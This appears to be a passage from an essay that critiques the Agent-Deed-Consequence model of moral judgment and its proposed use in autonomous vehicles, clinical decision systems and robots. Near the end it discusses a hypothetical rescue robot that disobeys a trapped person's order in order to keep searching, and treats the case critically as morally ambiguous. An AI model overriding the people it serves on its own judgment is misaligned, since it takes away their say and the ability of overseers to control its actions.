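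"Agent" means something different in each story. In the syphilis story it is how the man has treated his wife, and on the airplane it is what the instructor wants at that moment. In the workplace study it is a reputation for laziness, although the authors call it an intention. The agent's effect was about four times as large in the syphilis story as on the airplane, but this may be because fidelity and greed are different things rather than because the stakes were higher. Using only one story at each level of stakes makes it impossible to separate these explanations. Dubljević and colleagues acknowledge that features of the particular stories might explain why the components interacted differently.

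The wording of the question may also favour the deed. Participants in 2018 rated "what the man did", so they had good reason to concentrate on the lie.

The larger problem is that finding three effects doesn't show that three processes produced them. A valuer's estimate of a house goes up with its size, location and condition, but this doesn't show that the valuer assessed each one through a separate unconscious process. The valuer may have considered all three together, slowly and deliberately. Participants in these studies could have done the same, because they read or watched a story and then chose a number. Researchers would need something like time pressure or the distracting task from the CNI studies to show that the evaluations are fast and automatic, and they would need to disrupt one evaluation while leaving the others intact to show that they are separate.

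Some of the 2018 evidence suggests that the evaluations are not separate. In the interviews before the experiment, several people reasoned that a faithful husband who lies to his wife may have been faithful only because he never had the chance to cheat. They were using the deed to revise their opinion of the agent. Pflanzer and colleagues raise a similar worry about outcomes, since people may judge a driver reckless because the drive ended in a crash. If this happens, the components can still be useful for describing a story, but people are not evaluating them independently and then adding up the results.

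### Why the weights matter

Because the ADC notation leaves out weights, the same set of signs can stand for opposite verdicts. In an invented example, a good agent does a bad deed with good consequences (A+, D−, C+), and each good component scores +1 and each bad one −1. If all three have a weight of 1, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = +1, and the verdict is positive. If the deed has a weight of 3 and the others stay at 1, the total is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, and the verdict is negative.

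In the real data, the same combination of components is rated positively in some stories and negatively in others. Dubljević and Racine's standard example of A+, D−, C+ is the lie to a killer, which comes out positive. In the second 2018 experiment, the syphilis story has the same combination when a faithful husband lies and turns out to be healthy. The published coefficients put his rating at about 4.3, below the scale's midpoint of 5.5. In the airplane story, an instructor who wants to protect people, cripples the thief and saves everyone gets about 8.3. A dedicated Alexandra who takes amphetamine and helps her group succeed gets about 2.8.

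The researchers recognize that the components' weights matter. Sattler and colleagues left open the rule for combining the components, and Pflanzer and colleagues recommend giving each one a numerical weight. The closest they come to a rule is that consequences count for more when lives are at stake. Dubljević and colleagues expected this in 2018, and responses to the airplane story supported it.

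But stakes alone can't determine the order of the components, because the order also changes among the other stories in the table, which all have low or moderate stakes. The deed comes first in the syphilis and workplace stories, the consequences come first in the 2026 text versions, and the agent comes first in the videos. Without a rule that sets the weights in advance, the model is still as easy to fit to mixed cases after the fact as it was in 2014.

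## Whether the model can justify decisions by people or machines

If researchers found the missing rule and could predict exactly how people weigh agents, deeds and consequences in any situation, they would know what people think a driver should do, but not whether people are right. Philosophers call this the is-ought problem. David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step.

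Dubljević takes this step in his 2020 paper on autonomous vehicles, where he calls the ADC model a promising "descriptive and normative" account. His argument seems to run like this:

1. People judge conduct by combining evaluations of the agent, the deed and the consequences.
2. A vehicle ought to act in ways that people would judge acceptable.
3. So a vehicle ought to act on a combination of the same evaluations.

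Experiments can support only line 1. Line 2 is a moral claim, and it isn't obviously true. Many societies approved of slavery, and a machine that matched their judgments would have helped to enforce it. Dubljević could defend line 2 by arguing that public judgment is usually correct, or that machines on public roads should respect public morality even when it is mistaken. The 2020 paper contains traces of both arguments.

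The same step appears in the group's later work. NC State's (2025) summary of the driving vignette study concludes from people's ratings that autonomous vehicles "should be designed to navigate" everyday moral situations as well as emergencies. In AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, Dubljević infers the technique's "tremendous potential for AI training" from the agreement among the philosophers in that study.

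Agreement among participants is some reason to expect other people to agree, but a much weaker reason to think the participants are right. The follow-up study also poses a problem for the plan, because a car trained on ratings from the study's readers would learn to break traffic rules, while one trained on ratings from its viewers would learn to obey them.

### Berker's objection

The best-known objection to drawing ethics from moral psychology, Berker's *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), is older than the ADC model. It responds to Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer, who thought that brain research gives people reason to distrust deontological intuitions and keep consequentialist ones.

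Berker reconstructs several arguments that Greene and Singer might be making. One is that emotional processes outside morality tend to be quick, unreliable heuristics, so deontological intuitions, which come from emotional processes, are unreliable too. Berker replies that nobody can call a process a sloppy shortcut to the right answer without already knowing the right answer. Psychologists who study mistakes about probability can calculate the right answer, but in ethics people disagree about what the right answers are.

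This reply also applies to the ADC model. Dubljević needs an independent way to check that his heuristics are reliable, just as Greene and Singer needed one to show that the heuristics theyCriticized were unreliable. Berker mentions a perfectly reliable heuristic, which is that a number is divisible by three if the sum of its digits is. Anyone can confirm this by doing the division, but there is no such calculation for how much blame a person deserves.

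Berker takes another of their arguments more seriously. It holds that people should distrust deontological intuitions because they respond to whether a harm is "up close and personal", which is morally irrelevant. He points out that the argument's force comes entirely from the premise about irrelevance, which comes from ordinary moral reflection, so the argument would be just as strong without any mention of emotion or the brain.

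A similar argument for the ADC model would be that vehicles should take agents, deeds and consequences into account because all three matter morally. This is plausible, but philosophers defended it long before anyone ran a vignette study. If the participants had ignored consequences, few people would conclude that a car may ignore them too.

Some of Berker's criticism doesn't apply to the ADC model. He objects that Greene and Singer favour consequentialist intuitions without showing that these are free of similar faults, but Dubljević and Racine don't favour any one kind of intuition. Berker also allows that science can help indirectly, which he compares to a friend suggesting a certain theorem to try. The suggestion may lead to a proof, but the proof doesn't depend on the friend's word. The ADC model could help in this way with the deadlocked disputes that Dubljević and Racine had in mind,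 though the two sides would still have to argue about which component matters more.

### Better in what sense?

Bruni, Mameli and Rini (2014), in *The science of morality and its normative implications*, ask what "better" means when a theorist claims that science can help people make better moral judgments. If it means morally better, the theorist needs a moral standard, and the argument is circular if that standard comes from the same judgments the theorist is trying to justify. If it means more useful, for example in reducing conflict, the claim needs evidence about the effects of judging one way rather than another, which is hard to collect.

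They apply this dilemma to three theories, of which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's is closest to the ADC model. Gigerenzer thinks people usually do well to rely on simple heuristics, but he accepts that the same heuristic can lead to good or bad decisions depending on the surroundings. For example, "Do what the majority of your group does" will produce racist behaviour in a racist society. The ADC model has a similar weakness in action analysis, since people learn which deeds count as wrong partly from those around them.

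The rest of the dilemma also applies to the model. If the claim that a vehicle ought to follow people's intuitions is a moral one, those intuitions can't be its only support. If it is a claim about usefulness, it means something like that vehicles following the model will cause fewer deaths, or earn more trust, than other vehicles.

The claim about usefulness looks like the better choice for Dubljević. People largely agree on what they want from traffic, and researchers can count collisions in a simulator much more easily than they can compare whole societies. But safety and trust may conflict. The 2020 paper cites a finding that people think vehicles should minimize total deaths but would rather buy one that puts its passengers first. Buyers might therefore place the most trust in a car that protects them at the expense of others.

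### The authors' answers

In their 2014 Behavioral and Brain Sciences commentary on the inherence heuristic, Dubljević and Racine grant that it helps a little to explain the tension between "is" and "ought". The heuristic is a tendency to explain the way things are by the inherent nature of the things involved, which can make existing arrangements seem right. Explaining why people infer "ought" from "is" does not justify the inference.

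Dubljević answered the objection more directly in 2020. He accepts that the is-ought gap is useful for exposing bad arguments, such as the argument that women should be paid less than men because they already are. But he thinks using the gap to rule out every appeal to facts would be excessive. He relies on the principle that "ought implies can". For example, men cannot give birth, so they cannot have a duty to do so.

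This shows that facts can rule out duties, but it doesn't help a programmer choose between two things a car can do, such as braking behind a truck or swerving around it.

Dubljević then argues that the model deserves a presumption in its favour. He says that people do judge in line with it and that it includes the intuitions behind virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. He leaves it to critics to show that the model is normatively inadequate.

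The appeal to three theories is the most attractive part of his case. Considering all three components would guard against the absurd verdicts that each theory gives on its own. But it would not tell anyone what to do when the components conflict. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that the three theories weight the components differently, so they can reach different verdicts.

Combining moral theories is like averaging the readings of three thermometers. Averaging helps if each is roughly accurate and they err in different directions, but if two are broken, the average is worse than the reading from the accurate one. A committed utilitarian thinks virtue ethics and deontology are wrong. Dubljević needs to show that the utilitarian is mistaken, and the fact that most people consult all three theories doesn't show it.

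He also argues that people can agree on practical rules without agreeing on a theory. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, for example, reached consensus on most questions despite considerable disagreement. This is a fair point about committees, but his comparison of moral disagreement between countries to driving on the left or the right is less convincing. Either side works if everyone uses the same one, but a rule about whom a car should hit can be wrong even if every country adopts it.

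Dubljević takes a more promising approach in *The Normative Implications of Recent Empirical Neuroethics Research on Moral Intuitions* (2021). He examines constructivism, broadly the view that people construct moral norms through reasoning or agreement rather than discovering them. He distinguishes between natural facts, social facts and social constructs, and argues that moral intuitions could serve as "the factual basis for ethics". He concludes cautiously that the normative ambitions of models like his "are not necessarily always misguided".

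Constructivism could supply the missing premise. If norms are valid because people would agree to them under fair conditions, then what people find acceptable is at least relevant to whether a norm is valid. But a survey is a poor substitute for such agreement, because participants rate a story on their own, without hearing from anyone the norm would burden.

### What the letters mean for a vehicle

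A car has no character, intentions or sense of duty. In the 2020 paper, Dubljević says programmers don't need to give it any, because "functional equivalents" are enough. The deed component becomes obedience to traffic law, and the consequences component becomes the number of people a collision would hurt, which the car estimates with facial recognition.

For the agent component, he borrows a military technology called "identification friend or foe", in which transponders broadcast what kind of vehicle or person is approaching. The system would tag law-abiding road users as friends (A+), harmless rule-breakers as neutral or unknown (A?), and people who cause serious harm, such as hit-and-run drivers, as enemies (A−).

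His main example resembles the 2016 attack in Nice, where a man drove a truck into crowds and killed 86 people. Five terrorists in a truck are ramming pedestrians and driving head-on at self-driving cars. One car can either collide with the truck or swerve and kill a pedestrian. A "utilitarian" car kills the pedestrian, because one death is better than five. A "selfish" car does the same to protect its passenger and avoid expensive damage. Cars that use the ADC model would tag the truck as an enemy and not count the five terrorists' lives as outweighing the pedestrian's. Cars without passengers might even block the road.

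The ADC cars do better here, but the alternatives are very crude. A utilitarian who considered more than the next collision would also want to stop the truck, to save the people it was about to kill.

The example also changes what the agent component means. When someone lies to a killer, A evaluates the liar as good and D evaluates the lie as bad, so both concern the person acting. In the truck example, D concerns a law that the car would break by swerving, but A evaluates the terrorists instead of the car and helps determine whose life counts for less.

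The vignette studies can't support that use, because their participants rated a person's conduct given that same person's character or motives. Reducing protection for people tagged as enemies needs a separate moral argument, as well as an answer for the case where the truck contains a hostage.

The group's later work has moved away from such emergencies. In an abstract published by NC State (2023), the researchers reject trolley dilemmas for studying traffic because they leave out character and can't capture mundane, low-stakes driving. They propose everyday scenarios in virtual reality instead. Pflanzer and colleagues define the agent component as the driver's character and intentions, the deed as compliance with traffic rules and the consequences as the outcome of the manoeuvre. A and D then apply to the same person again, but a fully driverless car has no such person to evaluate.

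In *Moral Complexity in Traffic* (2025), Cecchini and Dubljević held that an ethical framework for automated driving should be able to merge several ethical considerations and also investigate whether they are consistent. The 2020 paper had concentrated on merging them.

### Lozano's search for a foundation

Lozano (2026) gives one of the fullest responses from outside the group in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation*, which discusses clinical decision support systems, programs that help doctors with diagnosis and treatment. He thinks the ADC model surpasses rationalist and intuitionist models in many respects. But he says that all of these models are descriptive, with no proposal for how people should think about moral issues. This contradicts Dubljević's claim that the ADC model is also normative.

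Lozano would still use the model to train a clinical system, in three steps. First, designers write scenarios and vary the agent, the deed and the consequences. In one scenario, an honourable person keeps a promise and a company goes bankrupt. Experts then score each component and justify their scores, independently and then in meetings. Finally, programmers train the system on the scores, and experts review its recommendations.

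He doesn't think this procedure is enough to make the system's advice legitimate, so he turns to the discourse ethics of the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel, Jürgen Habermas and Adela Cortina. On this view, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a free discussion among equals.

Lozano's reasons largely concern hospitals. When an opaque system recommends a treatment, doctors may defer to it and patients may lose their say. A hospital may also put saving money ahead of the patient. Lozano requires the agreement of those affected to prevent experts from deciding alone and powerful groups from making deals that suit themselves. Lozano also wants clinicians to remain responsible, with the system supporting their judgment rather than replacing it.

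Lozano takes from discourse ethics a premise that the ADC model lacks, that a machine ought to follow norms the affected people could accept after discussion. People's ratings of agents, deeds and consequences could be useful evidence in that discussion, but they couldn't settle it. Lozano's own training procedure falls short of this standard because only experts deliberate in it. Patients, or at least somebody to speak for them, would need to take part too.

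### METHAD and the robot in the rubble

The comparison with METHAD began as a criticism by the ADC group. Meier and colleagues (2022) built METHAD, an algorithm that advises on ethical problems in clinics, using the principles of the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. In *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, Coin and Dubljević (2022) report that METHAD agreed with ethicists on 92% of the cases used to train it and 75% of the test cases.

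They criticize METHAD for requiring users to enter subjective numbers. They say its lack of a neutral midpoint biases it towards medical intervention. They also object that it counts consequences twice, as benefits and as harms, but leaves out fairness.

Meier and his co-authors replied to their commentators in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* In the abstract on PhilArchive, they separate the commentators' specific criticisms of METHAD's development from the broader question of whether anyone should use such systems. Most of Coin and Dubljević's points are specific criticisms.

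Coin and Dubljević propose to score each ADC component from −2 to +2, with 0 for missing information. This improves on plain plus and minus signs because it can distinguish a small lie from a threat of torture. But somebody still has to choose the numbers, so their complaint about subjectivity also applies to their own model. They report no test of a working ADC system to compare with METHAD's 75%, though that figure measures only agreement with ethicists, who could be wrong.

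The two projects also have different aims. METHAD gives advice, while Coin and Dubljević want to know whether a machine could be allowed to decide. They imagine a rescue robot in a collapsed building. It finds one conscious person with a trapped leg and one unconscious person with a head wound. There may be others further in, and the rest of the building could collapse at any moment. In one version, the robot amputates the leg with the person's consent. It then disobeys that person's order to take both victims out, searches further and saves four people.

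Coin and Dubljević want various groups of people to evaluate stories like this before anyone builds such a system. But those people would know that everyone survived, which the robot couldn't know when it made its choice. If the building had collapsed during the search, the same decision could have killed the two people the robot had already found, and the ratings would probably be much lower. A robot trained on such ratings would be learning partly from outcomes that depended on luck. Its designers need to know how much risk people think it should take, and they can't learn that from ratings of a story whose ending is known.

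Coin and Dubljević assume, however, that machines would at first decide only in morally unambiguous cases, where all three components are good or all three are bad. The robot's choice to disobey the order and keep searching is not such a case. In unambiguous cases, a virtue ethicist, a deontologist and a utilitarian would already agree on what the robot should do.
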